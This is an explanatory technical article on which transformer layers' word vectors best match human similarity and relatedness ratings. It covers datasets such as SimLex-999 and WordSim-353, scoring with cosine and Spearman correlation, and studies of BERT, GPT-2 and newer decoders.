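# Which transformer layer best matches human judgments of word meaning

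## Layers, word vectors and human similarity ratings

A transformer is a type of neural network that turns text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and rewrites them in a series of steps called layers. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls it the standard architecture for building large language models. Each vector is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and words with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. Every layer produces a new vector for each word.

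Psychologists and linguists have been asking people how alike words are since the 1960s. Researchers now compare those ratings with the vectors from each layer of a model to find which layer matches them best, and so learn where in the model something like word meaning can be read. The best match is seldom the final layer, but which layer it is depends on the model, the human task and the way researchers obtain a vector for a word.

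### One word on its way through the layers

A transformer operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Potts's lecture slides, *Distributed word representations*, the word *kitten* is split into two tokens, *kit* and *ten*, before it enters BERT, a widely studied model from Google. The model looks up each token's vector, called the input embedding, in a table. Researchers often call this layer 0 because no layer has processed the vector yet. At this step, BERT also adds a vector for the token's position in the text, so the same token can have different layer 0 vectors in different places.

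Each layer then adds two things to the vector. If we leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the update for one token is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, known as its hidden state. The term $a_\ell$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The term $f_\ell$ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) describe the running sum as the token's residual stream. Attention is the only route by which the rest of the sentence can affect a word's vector.

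The model multiplies its last hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary to give every token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts all the layers together to improve these predictions. It does not reward a middle layer for matching human ratings, so any agreement researchers find there is a by-product.

BERT-base, the standard small version of BERT, has 12 layers. Counting the input embedding, it produces 13 vectors per token, each 768 numbers long, so the two tokens of *kitten* have 26 vectors. A researcher who wants one vector for the whole word at layer 5 has to get it from two token vectors, usually by averaging them, taking the larger value in each position, or keeping only the last token's vector.

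### Encoders, decoders and context

BERT is an encoder trained to predict a hidden word in a text from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). Decoders such as Meta's Llama models predict the next token, using attention only to the tokens before it.

In a decoder, the vector for *bank* is identical at every layer in sentences beginning "The bank gives out loans" and "The bank of the river", because the text up to that point is the same. The words that distinguish the two senses come later and can only affect the vectors of later tokens. In an encoder, the two vectors differ from the first layer on. A decoder also computes its vector for the first piece of *kitten* without the second piece, which is a good reason to prefer a word's last token in decoders.

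Older methods such as word2vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it, avoid these complications by giving each word type, meaning the word as a dictionary entry, one static vector regardless of context. The financial and river senses of *bank*, for example, share a single vector (Surdeanu and Valenzuela-Escárcega, 2024, *Contextualized Embeddings and Transformer Networks*). A transformer's hidden states are contextual, so each occurrence of a word has its own vector.

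Most human ratings concern word types, because the rater sees two words without a sentence. A transformer only has vectors for occurrences of a word, so researchers must choose a way to get a vector for the type, called the extraction method. They can feed in the word alone, which Potts calls simple but potentially unnatural. They can also place it in a fixed prompt or average its vectors over many sentences.

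Human raters saw words in pairs, so giving a model each word alone does not quite match what they saw. In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) defend rating words without sentences partly by arguing that the second word of a pair can clarify the first. Someone who reads *bank* next to *shore* will think of a river, but a model that processes the two words separately lacks that context.

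### Similar or merely related

RG65, which Rubenstein and Goodenough published in 1965, is the oldest rating set still in use. Each participant received 65 slips of paper, each with a pair of nouns, sorted them by "similarity of meaning", and then scored every pair from 0.0 to 4.0 (Szumlanski, Gomez and Sims, 2013, *A New Set of Norms for Semantic Relatedness Measures*). The ratings have proved very stable. When Miller and Charles repeated the exercise with 30 of the pairs in 1991, their average ratings correlated with the originals at 0.97.

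WordSim-353 followed in 2002. *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (Gabrilovich, 2002) reports that 13 people rated the first 153 pairs and 16 people rated the other 200, on a scale from 0 (totally unrelated) to 10 (very closely related or identical). The muddled instructions asked for a "similarity score" but described the scale in terms of relatedness, and they told raters to treat antonyms as similar.

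*Coffee* and *cup* score 6.8 in WordSim-353, higher than *car* and *train*. Hill and colleagues objected that coffee and cups have almost nothing in common, because one is a drink and the other is a solid object with a handle. The two words are related, because the things occur together, but they are not similar in the way that *cup* and *mug* are. Likewise, *car* is similar to *bike* but only related to *petrol*.

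The distinction between similarity and relatedness matters a great deal for language models because they learn from the contexts in which words appear. *Coffee* and *cup* often appear in the same sentences, so a model may well place their vectors close together, and a test that rewards this closeness can't be used to detect that the model has confused relatedness with similarity. RG65 contains similarity ratings, but its low-rated pairs are mostly unrelated as well as dissimilar, so a pure measure of relatedness would also do well on it.

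Hill and colleagues designed SimLex-999 to fill this gap. They drew 900 pairs from about 72,000 in a free-association database, where people had written the first related word that came to mind for each cue, so nearly all of SimLex-999 consists of related words. They then added 99 random pairings. The dataset has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. The instructions for raters used *cup* and *mug* as an example of synonyms, *alligator* and *crocodile* as near-synonyms, and *car* and *crash* as words that are related but not similar. Five hundred Americans rated the pairs on a slider from 0 to 6, with about 50 people rating each pair, and the team rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 10.

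In SimLex-999, *student* and *pupil* score 9.40 and *attention* and *awareness* score 8.73, although people rarely produce *awareness* when prompted with *attention*. *Smart* and *dumb*, one of the more strongly associated pairs, score 0.60. Similarity and association differ most for antonyms, so a layer that puts opposites close together will score lower on SimLex-999 but not on WordSim-353.

Ordinary raters clearly score word pairs differently when the question asks for similarity rather than relatedness. When Hill and colleagues had 100 new people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex-999 instructions, the average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. Old and new ratings correlated at 0.73 on a subset built around similar words, but at only 0.38 on a subset built around related ones. Szumlanski and colleagues did the reverse, asking for relatedness on pairs that Miller and Charles had used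 for similarity. *Journey* and *car* rose from 1.16 to 3.00 out of 4, while *car* and *automobile* barely changed. Still, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.91 across all 30 pairs, so a layer can score fairly well on both kinds of test without separating similarity from relatedness, especially when the test contains few pairs like *journey* and *car*.

Two later datasets extend the SimLex-999 method. Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2016) thought SimLex-999's 222 verb pairs were too few, so in *SimVerb-3500* they collected ratings for 3,500 pairs covering 827 verbs. *To reply* and *to respond* score 9.79, *to snore* and *to snooze* 4.15, and *to stay* and *to leave* 0.17. In *Multi-SimLex*, Vulić, Baker and colleagues (2020) built a set of 1,888 English pairs, had it translated into 11 other languages, and collected at least ten ratings per pair in each language. The English set includes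 all 999 SimLex-999 pairs and 244 from SimVerb-3500, with new ratings, so the three datasets are not independent tests of a layer.

| Dataset | Pairs | What raters judged | Agreement between two raters | Agreement of one rater with the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG65 | 65 | similarity | – | – |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | mostly relatedness | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | similarity | 0.67 | 0.78 |
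| SimVerb-3500 | 3,500 | similarity | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Multi-SimLex | 1,888 per language | similarity | – | 0.74 (mean of 12 languages) |

In the last two columns, 0.78 is a fairer human benchmark for SimLex-999 than 0.67, because researchers score a model against the average of many people's ratings. The 0.67 figure, which people often treat as the human ceiling, measures agreement between pairs of individuals, whose ratings are noisy, so a layer that reaches 0.70 has not outperformed human raters.

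### Choosing among three words

Another weakness of rating scales is that people use the numbers differently. Hill and colleagues had to shift the ratings of 32 respondents by one point because they scored everything high or everything low. Asking people to choose among three words avoids this problem. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes two forms of the task. In the anchored form, a participant gets a reference word, such as *cup*, and picks whichever of two other words is more similar to it. In the odd-one-out form, the participant picks the word that fits least with the other two.

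In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) use a layer's vectors to choose the option closer to the anchor, then count how often that choice matches the majority of human raters. They use an existing set of such choices called 3TT. They also note that the question does not specify which type of similarity people should use. Given *cup*, with *mug* and *coffee* to choose from, most people would presumably pick *mug*. But if the options are *coffee* and *plate*, a person has to decide whether going together counts as similarity, whereas SimLex-999 carefully distinguishes the two.

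### Scoring a layer

To compare a layer with human ratings, researchers need a number for how close it places two words. Almost all of them use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths do not affect it.

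A cosine of 0.6 does not correspond to any particular rating out of 10. In some layers nearly all cosines are high, because the vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions (anisotropy). Researchers therefore compare only the order of the pairs, with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the $n$ pairs once by human rating and once by cosine, take the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each pair, and compute

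$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 when the two orders are the same and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. (With tied ranks, one computes the ordinary Pearson correlation of the ranks instead.)

Suppose a tiny dataset has four pairs, with these invented numbers:

| Pair | Human rating | Rank | Model cosine | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup – mug | 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
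| cup – bowl | 7 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| cup – coffee | 4 | 3 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| cup – cloud | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 2)/(4 \times 15) = 0.8$. The layer's one error is to place *coffee* closer to *cup* than *bowl* is, which again confuses relatedness with similarity. A layer that swapped *mug* and *bowl* instead would also score 0.8, so layers with the same score can make different errors.

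Researchers then repeat the calculation with the vectors from the next layer. If the similarity between *cup* and *bowl* rises to 0.75 there and the other similarities stay the same, the score rises to 1. Repeating this at every layer of BERT-base gives 13 scores, which researchers plot as a curve from input to output. To compare models of different sizes, they use relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the number of layers. Layer 6 of 12 and layer 16 of 32 therefore both have a relative depth of 0.5.

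The highest point of such a curve can be due to sampling error. For two unrelated rankings, the standard error of $\rho$ is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is about 0.12 for the 65 pairs of RG65 and 0.03 for SimLex-999. The gaps between layers of one model usually have less error than this because the layers share the same test pairs, but a peak 0.01 above its neighbours on a small dataset does not show which layer is best.

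Besides presenting a word alone or in a sentence, researchers can vary which part of a layer they take vectors from and what else the prompt contains. Linhardt and colleagues take vectors from the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer as well as from the residual stream. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts examples of descriptions matched with words into the prompt before extracting vectors, then scores them on SimLex-999 and on odd-one-out choices.

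The question of which layer best matches human judgments therefore has no definite answer without a specified model, set of judgments and method of extracting word vectors. For example, one could ask which layer of BERT-base orders the SimLex-999 pairs most nearly as people do, when the model is given each word alone and the vectors of the word's tokens are averaged. Changing the model, the judgments or the extraction method could change the answer.

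## Static vectors distilled from each layer

Between 2019 and 2021, several groups distilled a word's many vectors at each layer into a single static vector to compare the layer with human ratings of word types. This let them score each layer with the tests long used for word2vec. Most found the best match with human ratings in the lower layers, but that result depends a good deal on how many sentences they used and whether they allowed a word more than one vector.

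### How much a word's vectors vary

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, first measured how much a word's vectors change from sentence to sentence. The study covered BERT-base, GPT-2 (a 12-layer decoder from OpenAI) and ELMo, an older model with two recurrent layers instead of transformer layers. The sentences came from a series of sentence-similarity tests in which the same words appear in different contexts. For example, one sentence describes a dog running on a road, and another describes a dog trying to get bacon off its back.

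The main measure was self-similarity, the average cosine between the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a word's $n$ occurrences at one layer:

$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2 - n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k \neq j}\cos(x_j, x_k)$$

A self-similarity of 1 means that the layer gives the word the same vector in every sentence. Even two random words have a cosine of almost 1 in GPT-2's last layer, so Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine between random words at the same layer from the self-similarity. The corrected self-similarity fell from the lower layers to the upper ones in all three models, and GPT-2's vectors depended most on context. *The*, *of* and *to* had some of the lowest values although they hardly have multiple senses, so the variety of sentences a word appears in seems to matter more than the number of its meanings.

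Ethayarajh then asked how well one vector could stand in for all of a word's occurrences. The calculation stacks the $n$ vectors into a matrix and finds the single direction that captures most of their variation, called the first principal component. If the matrix has singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ in descending order, that direction's share of the variance is

$$\text{MEV}(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

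After a similar correction for random words, the average share was below 5% in every layer of every model. Ethayarajh concluded that static vectors would be a poor replacement for contextual ones.

The 5% figure probably shows that a word's vectors scatter around their mean in many directions, but not how far they lie from it, which is what matters if the mean is to represent the word. For vectors of equal length, the direction of their mean alone accounts for a share of the total squared length at least as large as their average cosine. Random words in GPT-2's layers 2 to 8 already have an average cosine of about 0.6, so the uncorrected share for a single word should be at least 60%. Ethayarajh reported about 30%, most likely because the software subtracted each word's mean before computing the variance, as most software for principal components does.

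Ethayarajh used the first principal component as a static vector and scored BERT-base on SimLex-999 at 0.315 for layer 1, 0.320 for layer 2, 0.221 for layer 11 and 0.233 for layer 12. Layers 3 to 10 scored between 0.221 and 0.320. GPT-2 scored 0.174 at layer 1 and 0.140 at layer 12. BERT's lower layers did better, but Ethayarajh published no score for the input embedding, so these numbers can't show whether any layer improved on it.

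The study's scores are also oddly low. GloVe, an older static method that learns from how often words occur together, scored only 0.194 on SimLex-999, whereas *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) reports 0.37 to 0.48 for static methods. The study's ranking of the layers is therefore more trustworthy than its finding that BERT's vectors beat GloVe's.

### Averaging over sentences

A simpler procedure soon replaced principal components. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, wanted a method with nothing to train, so that any agreement with human ratings had to come from the model itself. For *kitten* at layer 5 of BERT-base, it works like this:

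1. Sample sentences from Wikipedia that contain the word.
2. Run each sentence through the model and take the layer 5 vectors of the tokens *kit* and *ten*.
3. Combine the two into one vector for that occurrence.
4. Combine the vectors of all the occurrences into one vector for the word type.

In symbols, with $n$ sentences and $k$ tokens per word, and with averaging at both steps, the static vector at layer $\ell$ is

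$$v_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h_\ell^{(i,j)}$$

where $h_\ell^{(i,j)}$ is the hidden state of the word's $j$-th token in sentence $i$. Bommasani and colleagues also tried taking the smallest or largest value in each position, and, for step 3, keeping only the last token. Averaging at both steps worked best. It also beat feeding in the word alone by a wide margin.

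The vectors were tested on RG65, WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500, which together contain 4,917 pairs and 2,005 different words. The sentence counts are totals for all of these words, so 100,000 sentences means about 50 per word and a million means about 500. The number per word varies widely, because common words appear in far more of the sampled sentences than rare ones. A word that appeared in none of them got the vector of the word alone, so the results for small samples mix two extraction methods.

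With 100,000 contexts, BERT-base did best in layers 0 to 3, and its scores dropped sharply after layer 3. Layer 1 was best on RG65 (0.698) and WordSim-353 (0.702), and layer 3 was best on SimLex-999 (0.501) and SimVerb-3500 (0.349).

The next table shows results on the two larger similarity datasets when the sample grew to a million. Each cell gives the best layer, followed by its score. RoBERTa is a retrained version of BERT, XLNet is trained to predict words in shuffled orders, and DistilBERT is a small model trained to imitate BERT.

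| Model | Layers | SimLex-999, 100,000 contexts | SimLex-999, 1 million | SimVerb-3500, 100,000 contexts | SimVerb-3500, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 3 (0.501) | 3 (0.513) | 3 (0.349) | 4 (0.395) |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1 (0.504) | 15 (0.524) | 9 (0.369) | 10 (0.428) |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 0 (0.510) | 5 (0.537) | 0 (0.421) | 4 (0.444) |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 0 (0.496) | 18 (0.532) | 0 (0.380) | 9 (0.430) |
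| XLNet | 12 | 1 (0.519) | 4 (0.545) | 3 (0.404) | 4 (0.492) |
| XLNet | 24 | 6 (0.550) | 9 (0.587) | 3 (0.455) | 6 (0.525) |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 0 (0.508) | 0 (0.510) | 1 (0.321) | 3 (0.354) |

With more contexts, the best layer was higher in most models, sometimes by several layers. RoBERTa-base did best at layer 0 on all four datasets with 100,000 contexts. With a million, its best layer rose to 5 on SimLex-999 and 4 on SimVerb-3500 but stayed at 0 on RG65 and WordSim-353.

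BERT-large's best layer on SimLex-999 jumped from 1 to 15, but the layers' scores were very close. With 500,000 contexts, layer 1 scored 0.5114 and layer 6 scored 0.5116. When scores are this close, a small change in the sample can move the best layer by many layers. Verbs provide firmer evidence of a difference between layers. On SimVerb-3500, which has more than three times as many pairs, BERT-large scored 0.369 at layer 1, 0.406 at layer 6 and 0.415 at layer 10, again with 500,000 contexts. Verbs may gain more from the later layers because a verb's meaning depends so much on its subject and object, as "run" does in "run a race" and "run a company".

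GPT-2 did worse than the encoders on most of these tests. Its 12-layer version scored only 0.284 on RG65 with 10,000 contexts and 0.516 with 100,000, against 0.698 for BERT-base. Its best layers with 100,000 contexts were 1, 0, 2 and 6 on the four datasets. Bommasani and colleagues did not test GPT-2 with more contexts, so it is unclear whether its best results would have shifted to higher layers too.

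### Why more sentences favour the upper layers

Bommasani and colleagues suggested that upper layers benefit from a larger sample because their vectors vary more between sentences. A short calculation shows how this works. Write a word's vector in sentence $i$, at a given layer, as

$$x_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\mu$ is the word's average vector over all the sentences it could appear in, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part that depends on this particular sentence. The $\varepsilon_i$ average out to zero. Call their expected squared length $\sigma^2$. If the sentences are independent, the average of $n$ vectors has an expected squared error of

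$$E\,\|\bar{x} - \mu\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\,\|\varepsilon_i\|^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

because the cross terms between different sentences average to zero. Going from 50 sentences per word to 500 therefore removes 90% of the remaining noise at every layer. In a lower layer there was little noise to begin with. In an upper layer, where Ethayarajh found that context changes the vectors most, there was a lot.

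Noise in the vectors becomes noise in the cosines, with a variance of roughly $c/n$, where $c$ is larger in noisier layers. If the noise-free cosines have variance $s^2$ across the word pairs, a standard formula for correlations with a noisy measurement gives

$$\rho_n \approx \frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1 + c/(n s^2)}}$$

Here $\rho_n$ is the layer's score with $n$ sentences per word, and $\rho_\infty$ is the score it would reach with unlimited sentences. The formula is for Pearson correlation and holds only roughly for Spearman's. As a made-up example, suppose a lower layer has $\rho_\infty = 0.50$ and $c/s^2 = 5$, while an upper layer has $\rho_\infty = 0.53$ and $c/s^2 = 50$.

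| Sentences per word | Lower layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The upper layer overtakes the lower one at about 360 sentences per word, which is possible only because the upper layer's limit, $\rho_\infty$, is higher. Averaging over more sentences removes noise, but it can't fix a poor match between a layer's average vectors and human ratings.

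BERT's top layers might score higher if their vectors were averaged over enough sentences. Gupta and Jaggi (2021), in *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models*, repeated the averaging with a full copy of English Wikipedia, about 54 million sentences. BERT-base's best layer was now 4 on SimLex-999 and 5 on SimVerb-3500, each one layer higher than with a million contexts. On RG65 and WordSim-353 it was still layer 1. They found that the scores levelled off as the corpus grew.

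Noise explains why the peak shifts up by a few layers, but not why the top layers of BERT-base do badly. Averaging over so many sentences should remove nearly all the noise for any reasonably common word, so the average vectors themselves must match human ratings less well in the upper half of the model.

### A small gain over the input and a large loss at the top

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) published the score of every layer in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, so readers can see how much better the best layer is than the others. They used a separate 12-layer BERT for each language and averaged each word's vectors over up to 100 sentences. They then compared the cosine similarities between word vectors with the Multi-SimLex ratings.

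| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.503 | 0.513 | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.484 | 0.459 | 0.435 | 0.402 | 0.361 | 0.362 | 0.372 | 0.390 |
| Finnish | 0.445 | 0.466 | 0.445 | 0.436 | 0.430 | 0.434 | 0.421 | 0.404 | 0.374 | 0.346 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.286 |

In English, the best layer scores 0.010 higher than the input embedding and 0.123 higher than the final layer. With 1,888 pairs per language, the standard error is about 0.023, so layers 0 to 4 are practically tied, but the drop towards the top layers is far too large to be chance. The Finnish scores show the same pattern, with the best layer 0.021 above the input embedding and 0.180 above the final layer.

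The input embedding reaches 98% of the best English score even though it makes no use of the rest of the sentence. Almost all of the agreement with human ratings is therefore already present in the table of input embeddings learned during training, so the peak at layer 1 doesn't mean that BERT works out the meanings of words in its first layer.

The layers improved scores more on other tasks that Vulić and colleagues tried. On English analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", accuracy rose from 0.220 at the input to 0.293 at layers 2 and 4, then fell to 0.229 at layer 12. They also fitted a map between the vectors of two languages to translate single words. The score rose from 0.310 at the input to 0.400 at layer 3 for English and German, and from 0.211 at the input to 0.303 at layer 5 for German and Finnish. The lower layers evidently add information about words, but little of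 it improves the match with similarity ratings.

Vulić and colleagues then averaged across layers as well as sentences, starting from the input embedding and adding one layer at a time. They reported that no single layer matched the best of these averages, and concluded that knowledge about word types is spread over several layers. The benefit was tiny for English similarity, where the best average scored 0.518, compared with 0.513 for layer 1 alone. It was large for translation between English and German, where the average of all 13 vectors scored 0.542, compared with 0.400 for the best single layer.

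Averaging over layers has a simple effect on the residual stream. If we again leave out layer normalisation, and write $u_j$ for everything that layer $j$ adds to a token's vector, then the average of layers 0 to $n$ is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{n} h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{j}{n+1}\right)u_j$$

With $n = 4$, the input embedding keeps its full weight, and the additions from layers 1 to 4 get weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Layer averaging therefore includes less of what each later layer adds, which helps explain why an average that includes the top layers does far better than the top layers alone. On the translation task, for words without any sentence, the average of layers 0 to 6 scored 0.432 over three language pairs, compared with 0.230 for layers 6 to 12.

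Increasing the number of sentences per word from 10 to 100 improved results consistently but only marginally in this study. The choice of layers can explain the apparent conflict with Bommasani and colleagues. The best setups of Vulić and colleagues relied on lower layers, where ten sentences already remove most of what little noise there is. BERT-base shows the same pattern on SimLex-999 in the earlier study. Its best score rose from 0.457 with about 5 sentences per word to 0.501 with about 50, and then only to 0.513 with about 500.

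### Several vectors per word

A single average gives *bishop* the same vector, somewhere between clergymen and chess pieces, whether it is compared with *rabbi* or *rook*. In *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, Chronis and Erk (2020) tried to use the other word in the pair to select the relevant use, as human raters do.

They ran up to 100 sentences per word through BERT-base and, at each layer, sorted the word's vectors into $K$ clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points and represents each group by its mean. With $K = 1$, the method is the same as averaging. For larger $K$, they took the similarity of two words to be the highest cosine between any cluster of one and any cluster of the other:

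$$\text{MaxSim}(w, w') = \max_{j,k}\ \cos\big(\pi_j(w), \pi_k(w')\big)$$

where $\pi_j(w)$ is the mean of the word's $j$-th cluster.

The best layers were now much higher. SimLex-999 scores peaked at 0.608, at layer 9 with five clusters, and SimVerb-3500 scores peaked at 0.531, at layer 8 with seven clusters. (Chronis and Erk numbered BERT's layers from 0 to 11, excluding the input embedding, so the layer numbers here are one higher than theirs.) Bommasani and colleagues had reached only 0.513 and 0.395 with the same model, using one vector per word and many more sentences.

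The noise in the upper layers, $\varepsilon_i$, is the part of a vector that depends on the sentence, and it includes a component shared by many sentences that use the word in the same way. Averaging over all sentences removes that component, while averaging within a cluster keeps it and still reduces the rest. The upper layers of BERT-base therefore contain information that agrees with human similarity ratings, but one average vector per word can't express it.

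People rate the similarity of *cat* and *lion*, for example, at 6.75 out of 10. At layer 9, the model's prediction was 5.79 with one vector per word and 6.33 with seven. MaxSim, which chooses the closest match between clusters, matched a cluster of sentences that often contrast cats with other animals to a cluster about lions that people had tamed or that lay down like lambs. It did not use the cluster in which cats are pets. With enough clusters, though, almost any two words will have some pair of uses in common, and Chronis and Erk thought this was why scores got worse again when they used many clusters.

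The final layer did best on relatedness. It scored 0.793 on MEN, which has 3,000 word pairs that people rated for relatedness. It scored 0.715 on a set of 130 verb pairs and 0.665 on the part of WordSim-353 that other researchers had selected to represent relatedness. Chronis and Erk concluded that BERT's layer 8 approximates similarity and its final layer approximates relatedness. They noted that the final layers are also the most specialised for one of BERT's two training tasks, judging whether one sentence follows another.

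There are good reasons to doubt that similarity and relatedness have separate places in the model. On the part of WordSim-353 selected for similarity, the best score was 0.826 at layer 10, and the final layer reached 0.825. The order of the two peaks also reverses when each word has only one vector. In five of the seven models that Bommasani and colleagues tested with a million contexts, WordSim-353, which mostly measures relatedness, peaked at a lower layer than both SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500. In BERT-base, for instance, it peaked at layer 1 and the other two at layers 3 and 4. Whether relatedness peaks above or below similarity thus depends on how researchers combine a word's occurrences.

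*Multi-Sense Embeddings for Language Models and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses a similar method on a larger scale, with up to 8,000 vectors and five clusters per word. It takes all its vectors from the last hidden layer, which the BERT-base results suggest is a sensible choice for relatedness but probably not the best for SimLex-999.

### Distilled vectors against older static ones

Bommasani and colleagues found that averaging BERT's vectors gave better static vectors than methods designed to produce them. BERT-large's best layers scored 0.524 on SimLex-999 and 0.730 on WordSim-353, compared with 0.442 and 0.684 for word2vec. In Vulić and colleagues' tests of word similarity in English, Finnish and Chinese, BERT's vectors also beat those of fastText, a successor to word2vec that also uses parts of words. These results suggest that BERT's layers contain something about word types that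 the older methods missed. But the older vectors came from different texts than BERT's, and word2vec's also had less than half as many dimensions.

Gupta and Jaggi removed both differences. They trained older methods on the same Wikipedia text they used to distil BERT and RoBERTa, and gave every word a vector of 768 numbers. The older methods included skip-gram, the version of word2vec that predicts a word's neighbours, and Sent2Vec, which predicts a missing word from the sum of the static vectors of the other words in its sentence. They also added a fifth dataset of 2,034 pairs containing rare words.

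| Static vectors | RG65 | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | Rare words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.826 | 0.714 | 0.406 | 0.272 | 0.485 | 0.541 |
| Sent2Vec | 0.781 | 0.741 | 0.503 | 0.330 | 0.425 | 0.556 |
| BERT-base, layer 3, averaged | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.520 | 0.389 | 0.434 | 0.543 |
| RoBERTa-base, layer 0, averaged | 0.673 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.442 | 0.466 | 0.560 |
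| X2Static from BERT-base | 0.742 | 0.730 | 0.546 | 0.444 | 0.547 | 0.602 |

In a fair comparison, distilled vectors are not consistently better than older static vectors, since Sent2Vec beats the best overall layer of BERT-base on average. RoBERTa-base is slightly ahead of Sent2Vec, but its best overall layer is the input embedding, which comes before any layer has processed the sentence. The older methods win clearly on RG65 and WordSim-353, where a measure of relatedness does well. The averaged vectors win on SimVerb-3500, and by less on SimLex-999, where a model has to tell similar words from related ones. Gupta and Jaggi used the same five datasets to choose the settings of the older methods and the best layers of BERT and RoBERTa, which gave both groups some advantage.

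The last row of the table is their own method, X2Static. It does not average a word's hidden states at all. For each sentence $S$, it computes a context vector $E$, which is the average of the last-layer vectors of all the words in the sentence. It then learns a new static vector $u_w$ for each word $w$ by minimising, over all words in all sentences,

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-u_w \cdot E}\right) + \sum_{w' \in N}\log\left(1 + e^{\,u_{w'} \cdot E}\right)$$

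where $N$ is a random set of other words. The first term pulls a word's vector towards the contexts in which it occurs, and the second pushes the vectors of the random words away from them. This is how Sent2Vec learns too, except that BERT now supplies the context vector. *How Can BERT Help Lexical Semantics Tasks?* (2019) had already brought contextual vectors into the training of static ones and reported the best results on a range of benchmarks.

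X2Static has the highest average score in the table. It uses the last layer of BERT-base, which matches human ratings poorly when researchers average a word's hidden states. That layer represents a word's context well, and a method that learns from context can turn this information into good word vectors. A low score for averaged vectors is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks information about word meaning.

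*A Comparative Analysis of Static Word Embeddings for Hungarian* (2025) found a similar ranking on analogies. X2Static did better than averaging or single words, and was the only BERT-based method among the top four. The other three were older static vectors, which scored highest in 10 of the 14 categories. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) fed single words to large language models such as Llama and found that their vectors did not always capture similarity better than those of earlier models. *One Word Is Not Enough* reached 0.69 on SimLex-999 by putting words into short prompts, compared with 0.48 for the best older static vectors it lists, but it does not compare layers.

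The layer-by-layer similarity scores described so far come from 2018 and 2019 models with at most 24 layers, and only GPT-2 processes text strictly from left to right. *Where meaning lives* (2026) applies the averaging method to ten encoder and decoder models and extracts vectors from the input and every layer. However, it tests these vectors by training linear probes to predict ratings of single words, so a layer can do well even if its cosines rank word pairs poorly.

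## Human choices about single words

Linhardt and colleagues tested 32 decoders, all newer than GPT-2, from six families, including Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models have between 270 million and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Seventeen had only learned to predict text (pretraining). The other fifteen had also been trained to follow requests (instruction tuning).

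In these decoders, agreement with people tends to rise until the later layers, whereas in BERT, a single averaged vector per word usually matched them best in the lower layers. But the human task and the extraction method also differed between the models, so the difference can't be attributed to decoder design alone.

### The three-terms task

The human choices come from the 3TT ("three terms task") dataset, which Borghesani and colleagues published in 2023. Its 6,433 words form 10,107 triplets, each with an anchor and two options. A group of 1,322 people judged 2,555 of the triplets, with at least 17 judgments for each. Linhardt and colleagues dropped 16 ties, which left 2,539.

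They fed each word to the model alone and kept the vector of its last token at every layer. From each vector they subtracted the layer's average over all words, which improved most scores slightly. A layer's choice is then the option with the higher cosine similarity to the anchor. Choice accuracy is the share of the $N$ triplets on which this choice matches the human majority:

$$\text{accuracy}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,m_\ell(t) = h(t)\,\big]$$

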